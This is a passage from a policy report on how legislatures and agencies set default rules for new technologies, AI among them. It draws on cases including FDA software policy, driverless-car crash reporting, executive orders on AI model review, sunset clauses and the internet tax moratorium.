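Dickinson contrasts this gradual process with early laws on elevators. Courts at first handled elevator accidents mainly under ordinary negligence law. Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of which now look silly. In many states nobody under 18 could operate an elevator faster than 200 feet per minute, and New York barred women from operating one before 7 a.m. Women complained that the real purpose was to reserve the jobs for men. But some states also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which probably saved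 lives, so the odd examples don't show that elevator laws did more harm than good.

A law written for a particular technology can go out of date quickly. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) criticise bills that decide which AI models are dangerous by how much computing power was used to train them. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for a few models will cover many. Legislators can instead use other measures, such as revenue. According to Roll Call, the House discussion draft of June 2026 aimed its main safety duties at developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

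Special rules can also protect large companies from small competitors. Dickinson notes that the small network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi when the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages. A company the size of Meta can afford the checks far more easily. This is a good argument against high fixed costs. Legislators can reduce those costs by exempting small companies, but an exemption is no help if a small company's product is as dangerous as a large one's.

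Dickinson and Frazier accept that general law will sometimes be inadequate and would allow narrow, temporary statutes in those cases. They also argue that slow courts do less damage than fast legislatures, since legislatures rarely correct their mistakes. Yet a law that gives companies more freedom can also be hard to repeal.

### What lawsuits miss

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and that it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

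Suppose a fault in a program costs each victim $1,000, and the company could fix it for $200 per victim. If only one victim in ten wins compensation, the company expects to pay $100 per victim. It saves money by leaving the fault in place, even though fixing it would be much better for society.

By Shavell's tests, liability should work fairly well for a car crash, where the victim knows about the injury and the manufacturer can usually pay. It works worse for hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they lost. It also works badly for an AI system that helps someone start a pandemic, because the damage would exceed what any company could pay and compensation could not undo it.

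Even successful lawsuits take years. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla steered into a highway barrier while its driver-assistance system was on, and Tesla settled with his family in 2024. In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal crash in 2019. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it did not have important crash data, but their expert recovered it from the car's computer.

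Evidence may be hard to interpret even when victims obtain it. Dickinson describes a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause might be a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between systems, and the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. He suggests that courts could leave the victim to rely on insurance, presume that the company was careless unless it proves otherwise, or make the company pay regardless of fault. All three options have roots in existing law, but they give companies very different reasons to be careful, and nobody knows which one a court will choose until it rules.

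In the worked example of a new AI use, everyone knows after one period of permission whether the use is harmful. Suppose instead that the facts come out with probability k, and that otherwise the use continues and again loses 2 on average. The total value of permission is then −4 + 9 × k × r, where r is the chance that the regulator can stop a harmful use after learning about it. If r is 0.8 and k is 0.5, permission is worth −0.4, which is worse than a ban, even though a ban reveals nothing about the use. Raising k to 0.9 makes permission worth 2.48. An inexpensive duty to report accidents can therefore justify permission where a ban would otherwise be better.

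ICLE wants agencies to monitor how AI products perform while they refrain from regulating, but general law does not guarantee such monitoring. Lawsuits make some facts public, as Dickinson and Frazier argue, but settlements often keep such facts private.

### The race with China

Supporters of permission often add that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China in AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes this. He argues that leads in AI don't last, because capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that removing safeguards makes every country more vulnerable to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control.

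His evidence that leads disappear quickly is strong, but a lead of a few months could still be valuable if AI is improving very fast. It could, for example, give defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers can find them. Rapid spread also weakens the case for national rules, because a dangerous capability that American law keeps off the market may soon be available in a model from abroad.

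Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges. One review he cites found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. AI developers might respond differently, since they can release products much faster than a carmaker can redesign an engine. But requiring developers to test a model for two weeks would probably shorten their lead only slightly, and the race to develop AI has almost no bearing on whether landlords or employers should have to explain AI decisions.

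### The FDA's draft policy on medical software

The FDA's policy on medical software shows how long a supposedly temporary permissive rule can last. The agency has regulated medical devices since 1976, and a program that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died.

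In September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on software. The agency planned to regulate software built into a device as part of that device, but it would generally not regulate a stand-alone program if a competent person could check the output before it affected a patient. A program that suggested diagnoses to a doctor would therefore not need approval.

The FDA revised the draft in 1989 but never made it final. In 2005 it withdrew the draft, explaining that software had become too varied and complex for the policy, and offered no general replacement. It issued guidance on mobile medical apps in September 2013, 26 years after the first draft. By then it had cleared about 100 such apps, while people could download tens of thousands of health apps.

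Law professor Nathan Cortez studied this history in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014). He was responding to Tim Wu, another law professor, who had argued that agencies facing an unfamiliar industry should often start with informal warnings because binding rules may soon be wrong. Cortez thinks warnings can help briefly, but that an agency may then never make a binding rule. Meanwhile, an industry grows up around the weak policy, which makes it harder to replace. He recommends that agencies use binding rules earlier and make them temporary if necessary.

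The FDA's policy may still have been good for simple programs. Approval would have been expensive, and a doctor could easily check a dose calculator. But because the agency had largely exempted the software from oversight, it learned little about how often doctors failed to catch the software's mistakes. In 2016 Congress similarly excluded some software from the definition of a device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

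That condition, which made sense for the programs of 1987, is harder to meet with modern AI because a doctor may be unable to tell why a model made a recommendation and may get used to accepting its answers. The FDA nevertheless loosened its guidance on this kind of software in January 2026.

### Automated driving in the United States

Automated driving provides better evidence because companies have to report crashes. American carmakers don't need federal approval to sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. No federal standard covers the software that drives the car, so a company can add it to a car with ordinary controls without NHTSA's approval.

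States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits for testing and for carrying passengers. Texas began with very few requirements, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring commercial operators to get state authorisation.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Her family settled with Uber within weeks, and prosecutors later charged the car's safety driver but not the company. Companies had no federal duty to report such crashes until June 2021, when NHTSA ordered them to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, which steers and brakes but, unlike automated driving, requires a human to pay attention.

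In the first ten and a half months, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving and 392 involving driver assistance. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the automated-driving crashes. Teslas accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance crashes, but NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these numbers. The order did not require companies to report miles driven, and Tesla could detect crashes remotely that other carmakers might miss.

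NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes instead of one, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because the car was towed. These changes reduce paperwork but make it slightly harder to spot a new problem. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, as Tesla has done.

A reporting duty works only if companies report honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine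 for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

Several recalls followed crashes or investigations:

| Date | Company | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Could move after a crash when it should have stayed still |
| December 2023 | Tesla | About 2 million | Driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive |
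| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Misjudged the movement of a towed vehicle |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Could hit utility poles |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Could hit gates and chains |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |

These recalls were mostly software updates, which a company can make much faster than it can replace a mechanical part. The school bus problem was harder to fix. Officials in Austin, Texas, reported several more violations after Waymo updated its software.

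Waymo has the longest driverless record. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers on similar roads, they had 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 80% fewer that caused any injury. Researchers can check the crash counts behind these figures against federal reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths because deaths are so rare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over Waymo's distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. It would have been almost impossible for companies to provide this proof if regulators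 had required it before allowing any commercial service. Meanwhile, about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024.

Permitting first therefore seems to have worked well for Waymo, but Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies will do as well. Under the same federal rules, a company with worse software may also operate legally until it causes enough crashes for NHTSA to act.

Cars without steering wheels or pedals face a more restrictive default, because some federal standards assume a human driver. A company can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 cars a year. General Motors applied in January 2018. According to ICLE, NHTSA took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its application in 2020. In 2025 NHTSA promised faster decisions and announced plans to rewrite standards on equipment that a driverless car may not need, such as windscreen wipers.

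### What an executive order can do

The president can also push the default towards permission or restriction, but an executive order can't create new powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The next president can revoke an order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

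The president can do some things without a statute. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Overriding state laws without one is much harder.

Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), explicitly directed officials to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws until a national standard exists. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and, as far as the law allows, deny those states some federal broadband money. It also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

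The order also told the White House to draft a bill overriding conflicting state laws. The bill had to leave in place state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI, along with most state rules on data centres. These exceptions don't apply to the task force, which could still challenge a child safety law.

None of these steps cancels a state law. For that, a court has to find that the law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. The task force can argue that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Conditions on grants also need a basis in the law that provided the money.

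The order asked the FTC to explain by March 2026 when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft arguing that a law like Colorado's 2024 act could be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even a final statement would only be the FTC's interpretation, and after *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to follow it.

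An order can still influence states that fear a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on the claims by xAI and the Justice Department, though its leaders had wanted changes since 2024. A state confident in its law can keep enforcing it. Congress has repeatedly declined to freeze state AI laws, so the order has made those laws riskier to pass but has not settled whether companies must obey them.

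### The voluntary review of advanced models

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the most capable AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days' access to a model before release.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final order published in the Federal Register, lets developers of certain models give the government up to 30 days to examine them before other trusted partners get access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough at hacking to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, so on paper the default stays permissive.

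Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then released it more widely after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic case was an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the system voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

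The Commerce Department did not need the June order to impose export controls, because Congress had given it wide powers over exports of sensitive technology in 2018. Courts have little power to review most decisions under that law. The administration could therefore restrict a model under an old statute while its new order promised not to require approval. (Anthropic has since put a later version of Fable on general release.)

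On the day Trump signed his AI order, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised it for keeping review voluntary but warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued after the GPT-5.6 decision that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. Just Security instead objected that a voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer or one that a foreign adversary controls.

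Both criticisms can be right. A company that wants government contracts and access to foreign customers has strong reasons to agree to a request, and may accept a delay that no law requires. A company that wants neither may ignore the request. The pressure to comply therefore depends more on how much a company needs the government than on how dangerous its model is.

The administration finished the details of the review in early August, but an official would not describe them to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and they were still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the review covers or whether developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

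This secrecy makes the review a poor interim rule even if the government's decisions are sensible. A smaller developer cannot prepare for tests it hasn't seen, and researchers cannot judge whether the tests catch dangerous models. A company that agrees to delay a release also has no formal decision to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, but only if the government discloses its reasons and courts can review them.

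## Putting an end date on the rule

The FDA meant its 1987 draft policy on medical software to be temporary, but the draft stood for 18 years because nothing forced the agency to replace it. Legislators can avoid this by writing an end date into an interim rule. The date puts pressure only on people who would be worse off once the rule ends, so what applies the next day matters at least as much as the date.

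### End dates, moratoria, reviews and triggers

When a sunset clause ends a rule, the law it displaced applies again, and that law can be stricter or looser than the expired rule. If a city's permit scheme for delivery robots lapsed, for example, anyone might be free to run them, or an old ban on motor vehicles on pavements might make them all illegal.

A moratorium can be a temporary ban on an activity or on new regulation of it, which are nearly opposite policies. For example, a two-year moratorium on police use of facial recognition stops that use, while a two-year moratorium on new facial recognition laws protects it from new restrictions.

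A review clause requires officials to study a rule but keeps it in force if they do nothing afterwards. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, must review its telecommunications rules every even-numbered year and consider whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. A review takes less work than a new vote and cannot end a useful rule by accident, but officials can file the report and change nothing.

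Legislators can also tie a change to a measurement instead of a date. Under federal law, a state must offer extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment among its insured workers rises far enough, without another vote. A state could similarly let a driverless-car company expand once its cars had covered 50 million miles with fewer serious injuries than human drivers cause. This works only if people trust the measurement, and the company would be counting the miles. The European Commission proposed a trigger of this kind, which would have started the AI Act's high-risk duties once technical standards were ready, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

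### Who has to win the vote

The only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law ends if the legislature does nothing, as Gersen explains in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). This matters because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. A new federal law in the United States normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can usually stop it.

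Suppose that three politicians must all agree to repeal or renew a rule, and that each independently has a 70% chance of wanting to keep it. The chance that all three want to repeal a permanent rule is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. The chance that all three want to renew a temporary rule is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The same politicians would therefore almost certainly keep a permanent rule but probably let a temporary one expire. Real politicians bargain and often belong to the same party, so the difference in survival rates is usually smaller.

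The first Congress argued about end dates in 1789, when James Madison wanted one on a tax on imports. Some members replied that a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal, and Madison won. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years.

An end date helps correct a mistaken rule but can also end a good one. In the worked example, a new AI use is safe with probability 0.7 and harmful with probability 0.3, and a ban from which others learn the facts is worth 7s, where s is the chance that the regulator lifts a needless ban. An end date raises s, but it also creates a chance, u, that a needed ban lapses because legislators are deadlocked. That risk reduces the ban's expected value by 0.3 × 30 × u = 9u, to 7s − 9u.

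If the end date raises s, the probability that a needless ban is lifted, from 0.1 to 0.9, the value of the ban changes from 0.7 to 6.3 − 9u. This is an improvement if u is below about 0.62. But if the regulator would have lifted a needless ban with probability 0.7 without an end date, the end date helps only if u is below about 0.16.

An end date on a permission has the reverse risk. Permission is worth −4 + 9r, where r is the chance that the regulator stops a harmful use. If the use becomes illegal at the end date unless the legislature renews the permission, r rises, but a safe use may also end by mistake. The expected loss from that mistake is 7 times its probability. A legislature that is often deadlocked should therefore be wary of end dates on rules that are probably right.

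### Whether the second decision is better

Gersen gives three reasons why a second vote may improve on the first. Legislators will know more by then. Public fear of a new risk may also have faded, so Congress can respond to a disaster immediately without committing itself for decades. Finally, lobbyists often know more than legislators, but a company that misled legislators before the first vote will have to face them again before the second.

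He also warns that legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully. If the first decision was right, a second vote takes effort and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good rule. He therefore recommends temporary laws mainly for subjects where people are very uncertain, as they are about many uses of AI.

Kysar (2011), another law professor, doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, found that many temporary laws last through repeated extensions. Her main case is a subsidy that Congress adopted for a local, temporary problem and that grew until it was very hard to repeal. *After the sunset* argues that even temporary laws that expire can have lasting effects, because they also influence behaviour that does not depend on enforcement.

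The best-known evidence on how often end dates close government bodies comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. These laws set an end date for each body they cover and require a review beforehand. By 1982, 36 states had one, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002). By 1990, 12 of those states had stopped using theirs because the reviews were expensive, interest groups lobbied hard and few bodies closed. The US Senate voted 87 to 1 in 1978 for a similar review of most federal programmes, but the bill never became law.

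*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counted 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 (about 21%) of the bodies or laws reviewed and renewed 401. But 79 of the 104 were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, legislatures ended 25 of 231, or about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none.

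Even these counts overstate how much regulation disappeared. Maryland abolished its board of electrologists, who remove hair with electric needles, but gave its work to a committee of the nursing board. Texas, which has one of the most active systems, has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes and to merge or transfer another 54, according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. In 2025 the Texas legislature did not pass a bill to renew its lottery commission, but it passed another bill that moved the lottery to a different agency.

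A review can be useful even if the agency is renewed, because the threat of closure gives the agency a reason to accept changes. The Texas commission calculates that the state gains $17 for every dollar it spends on reviews, and that 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. But the commission has an interest in reporting high returns, and a 2009 dissertation cited by Baugus and Bose found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

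These reviews mostly concern agencies and licensing boards, whose staff and licence holders have strong reasons to defend them. A rule on AI may have weaker defenders. Even so, the evidence suggests that legislators should not count on a rule disappearing on its end date.

### The internet tax moratorium

Members of Congress worried that a patchwork of state and local taxes would slow the growth of the internet, so in October 1998 they passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred new taxes on internet access for three years. The act also barred taxes that treated online sales worse than similar offline sales. A grandfather clause let 13 states keep their existing access taxes.

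When the ban on taxing internet access ended, states would be free to tax it, although many would first have to pass a new tax or extend an existing one to cover it. Internet providers and their customers therefore needed Congress to vote again to keep the ban, and states that wanted the revenue benefited if it didn't. Congress extended the ban eight times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, and then made it permanent.

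| Congress acted in | New end date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Covered broadband over phone lines; left states free to tax internet phone calls |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 | States that had repealed their old access taxes could not bring them back |
| September 2014 | 11 December 2014 | None |
| December 2014 | 1 October 2015 | None |
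| September 2015 | 11 December 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | 22 December 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | 1 October 2016 | None |
| February 2016 | None (permanent) | Remaining state taxes to end on 30 June 2020 |

The early renewals did some of what supporters of sunset clauses hope for. By 2004 some states were taxing broadband over phone lines as a telephone service, and Congress used the renewal to settle the matter. The ban had lapsed on 1 November 2003, more than a year before the renewal, but Congress made the renewal retroactive, so the lapse did little lasting damage.

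Congress seems to have learned less about whether the ban worked. The 2004 law ordered a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2006 the office reported that taxes on access had, at most, a weak effect on whether households bought broadband. In 2007 Congress extended the ban for seven more years. The Congressional Research Service later noted that only about 6% of offline adults gave the cost of access as their reason. It cited an estimate that the ban could cost states and local governments up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming that all of them would otherwise tax access.

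The last five extensions were part of spending laws, which Congress had to pass to keep the government open, and one lasted only 11 days. Congress had introduced the ban as a three-year pause that left existing taxes alone. A little over 17 years later, on 24 February 2016, it made the ban permanent in a law on trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021). Seven states were then still collecting a total of $563 million a year from their old access taxes, which they lost in 2020 because the permanent ban made no exception for them.

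### Safety rules for private spaceflight

In 2004, when private human spaceflight was just beginning, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. Congress wanted to let companies experiment with designs before officials set requirements. The FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. A company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and say that the government has not certified the craft as safe, and passengers must waive many of their legal claims.

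The ban was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, then through short extensions to 1 January 2025. In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence bill to extend it to 1 January 2028. Congress had not extended the ban further by 17 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

One exception lets the FAA issue a rule when a design or practice has caused or nearly caused a serious injury. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA could have responded with a rule but did not, and the investigators did not recommend one. No tourist or government astronaut has died on a US commercial flight.

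That record is weaker evidence than it seems. American companies had flown only 51 licensed or permitted missions with people aboard by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). One of the 36 suborbital flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 2.8%. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show by engineering analysis that the chance of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. To demonstrate that rate from flights alone with 95% confidence, a company would need about 800 in a row without a loss. At the pace of the past two decades, waiting another three or five years would not produce enough flights.

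Congress asked for a way to tell when the industry was ready. In 2017 the FAA proposed indicators, such as the number of companies, why people were flying, and progress on a voluntary system for reporting safety problems. But it set no targets, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that assessed the industry for the government, judged the indicators too vague to measure progress. An advisory committee that included the companies said readiness would come when flights were routine, which "could take decades". If a rule ends on a condition with no numerical target, each side can decide for itself whether the condition has been met.

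The FAA told Congress in 2023 that both it and the industry were ready for the ban to end. RAND also recommended letting the ban expire and found no evidence that the ban itself had helped the industry write safety standards. Companies disagreed with the FAA, and a SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the industry's technology at an immature stage. Companies also doubt that the FAA has enough staff to regulate the industry. In April 2025 a committee of industry representatives and experts saw no urgent need for new rules.

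The end date puts little pressure on the companies because very little changes when the ban ends. The FAA estimated in 2023 that a final rule would take about five years from the start of that committee's work in April 2023. When Congress extended the ban in 2024, the agency had been expecting rules to take effect in about April 2028, but it now can't propose one until January 2028. If it needed another five years from then, the rule would arrive in 2033, or it could arrive in mid-2031 if the committee's report saved the 18 months the FAA had allowed for it. Until then, passengers would fly under the same waivers as before.

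Congress could have avoided much of this delay by letting the FAA draft and propose rules before the end date, but barring them from taking effect until then. Companies would have known what rules to expect and had a stronger reason to offer Congress an alternative.

### Research bans that Congress renews every year

Some restrictive rules expire every year. A rider is a condition that Congress attaches to a spending law, and it normally expires when the funding does. Since 1996, a rider called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has barred the federal health department from funding research that creates human embryos for study or destroys them.

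If the rider lapsed, the department could fund such research but would not have to, so the choice would pass from Congress to the executive. The ban covers only federal money, and private research has continued throughout. California's voters also approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. If Congress passes no spending law, the rider lapses along with the money it restricts, so researchers gain nothing.

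Renewing a rule every year without changing it can also strengthen an interpretation that the legislature never voted on. Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying embryos, but they can grow the cells for years afterward. The department decided that it could fund work on the cells if somebody else had paid for the step that destroyed the embryo. Opponents sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court sided with the government, partly because Congress had kept renewing the same words while knowing that the department funded this research.

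The second rider, from December 2015, concerns embryos with heritable genetic changes. A company or doctor who wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application involving such embryos and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

If the rider lapsed, anyone wanting to edit embryos to produce children would still need approval from the FDA, which could refuse. A lapse would therefore be much less dangerous than if the rider were the only protection. But the rider also prevents the agency from judging any application on its merits. It has blocked mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to help women avoid passing on certain severe diseases. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and by July 2025 doctors there had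 reported eight births.

The two riders have end dates, but drafters of each year's spending bill generally start from the previous year's text, so anyone who wants to drop a rider has to raise the issue. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the genetic rider out of its draft bill, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

### The assault weapons ban, which lapsed

The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired after ten years, as Congress had specified. It prohibited the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles with military features, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and sell those already made. Congress also ordered a study of the ban's effects.

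Opponents of the federal assault weapons ban tried to end it early. In March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 for repeal, but the Senate did not take up the bill, and President Clinton would have vetoed it. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun companies from lawsuits, then defeated the whole bill 90 to 8. President Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote, and the ban ended on 13 September 2004. The end date allowed House leaders to end the ban by doing nothing, although a House majority had been unable to repeal it in 1996.

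The evidence did not settle whether Congress should renew the ban. Christopher Koper, the criminologist who led the official research, reported in 2004 that criminals were using assault weapons less often but could still get large magazines because so many old ones remained on the market. He thought it was too early to judge the ban's full effects, and he expected renewal to reduce gun violence only slightly, if at all. The exemption for existing weapons and magazines had delayed the results Congress needed to decide on renewal.

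When the federal ban ended, only state law applied, and most states allowed the weapons. Massachusetts had passed a law two months earlier to make its own ban permanent, so nothing changed for buyers there. In July 2022 the House passed a new federal ban by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not vote on it. Supporters of a ban now need to get a bill through the Senate, as opponents did in 1996 when they tried to repeal the old one.

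### Freezes on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large budget bill. Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce wanted a single set of national rules, and supporters argued that the moratorium would give Congress time to write them. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Senators then discussed a five-year version, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

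The freeze would have barred enforcement without repealing any state law. After ten years, the frozen laws would have become enforceable again unless the states had repealed them or Congress had acted. In the meantime, no federal standard would have applied beyond general law such as the FTC's power over deception.

AI companies now have a strong reason to seek a federal law because they dislike following different state laws. A ten-year freeze would have left them little reason to seek one until it was close to ending, while people who wanted protection would have had to win a vote in Congress over the companies' opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had supported a compromise, turned against the freeze and argued that Congress should pass federal protections, such as rules on children's online safety, before blocking the states.

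The length of a freeze also affects how much companies will spend to get it. Gersen calculates the value of a law that yields a benefit v every year as v + δv + δ²v and so on, where δ is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains if it arrives a year later. A permanent law is worth v ÷ (1 − δ), and a law that lasts n years is worth 1 − δⁿ times as much. If δ is 0.95, a three-year freeze is worth about 14% of a permanent one and a ten-year freeze about 40%.

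But AI companies may care much more about the next few years than about the 2030s, because they are competing for customers and market positions now, while the industry is young. ChatGPT was less than three years old when the Senate voted. If δ is 0.8, a three-year freeze is worth about 49% of a permanent one and a ten-year freeze about 89%. The formula ignores renewal, which would make a temporary freeze more valuable. A ten-year freeze might therefore be nearly as good for the companies as a permanent one, even though it sounds like a compromise.

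The House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, was more balanced because it paired its three-year override of state laws with federal duties. Unless Congress acted within those three years, states could then regulate AI development again, and the federal duties would remain. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have had to return to Congress within three years, with a record of how the federal duties had worked. The override might still have outlasted its end date, since the internet tax moratorium also began with a three-year term and Congress kept extending it until making it permanent in 2016.

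Any freeze also needs to define which laws it covers, and courts would have to interpret that definition. Under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a state tax rule in 2013 because it applied to online advertising deals but not to similar ones in print. In 2019 another Illinois court let Chicago apply its 9% amusement tax to streaming services, although the city taxed jukeboxes differently. A freeze on AI laws would raise harder questions, such as whether a general law against biased hiring counts as an AI law when a program makes the decisions. Companies and states could spend much of a three-year freeze arguing about what it covered.

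Some state AI laws already have end dates. Utah's 2024 statute requires some businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI, and created the office that runs the state's supervised trials. The statute was due to end on 1 May 2025, but the legislature extended it to 1 July 2027. The table shows what each measure leaves in force if nobody acts.

| Measure | End date | What applies the next day | Who would need a new law |
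|---|---|---|---|
| House freeze of 2025 (rejected) | Ten years after enactment | State AI laws, old and new | AI companies |
| House draft of June 2026 | Three years after the override begins | Federal duties and state laws on AI development | AI companies that want a single national rule |
| Utah's AI statute | 1 July 2027 | Utah's general consumer law | Supporters of disclosure and of the state's AI office |
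| Colorado's 60-day correction period | 2030 | The same duties, with no guaranteed time to correct a violation | Companies that want the extra time |

If Utah's statute expired, the effect would be mild, because a business that deceives customers about a chatbot could still break the state's general consumer law. Supporters of the statute would lose a specific duty whose violation is easy to prove, and trial participants would lose their supervisor. Colorado's end date works against companies, so they have a reason to ask for an extension and are well placed to get one.

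A legislature can choose a fallback that neither side likes. Congress could, for example, override state laws on advanced models for three years. The same law could let states regulate again and extend California's reporting duties nationwide if Congress had not passed a full federal standard by then. Companies would face more rules than they want, and California could no longer claim that its residents were better protected than people in other states. Like a statutory hammer, this would work only if Congress did not move the date. Congress will face a similar choice sooner, in 2027, when it must decide whether to let the spaceflight ban end.

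## Testing under supervision: regulatory sandboxes

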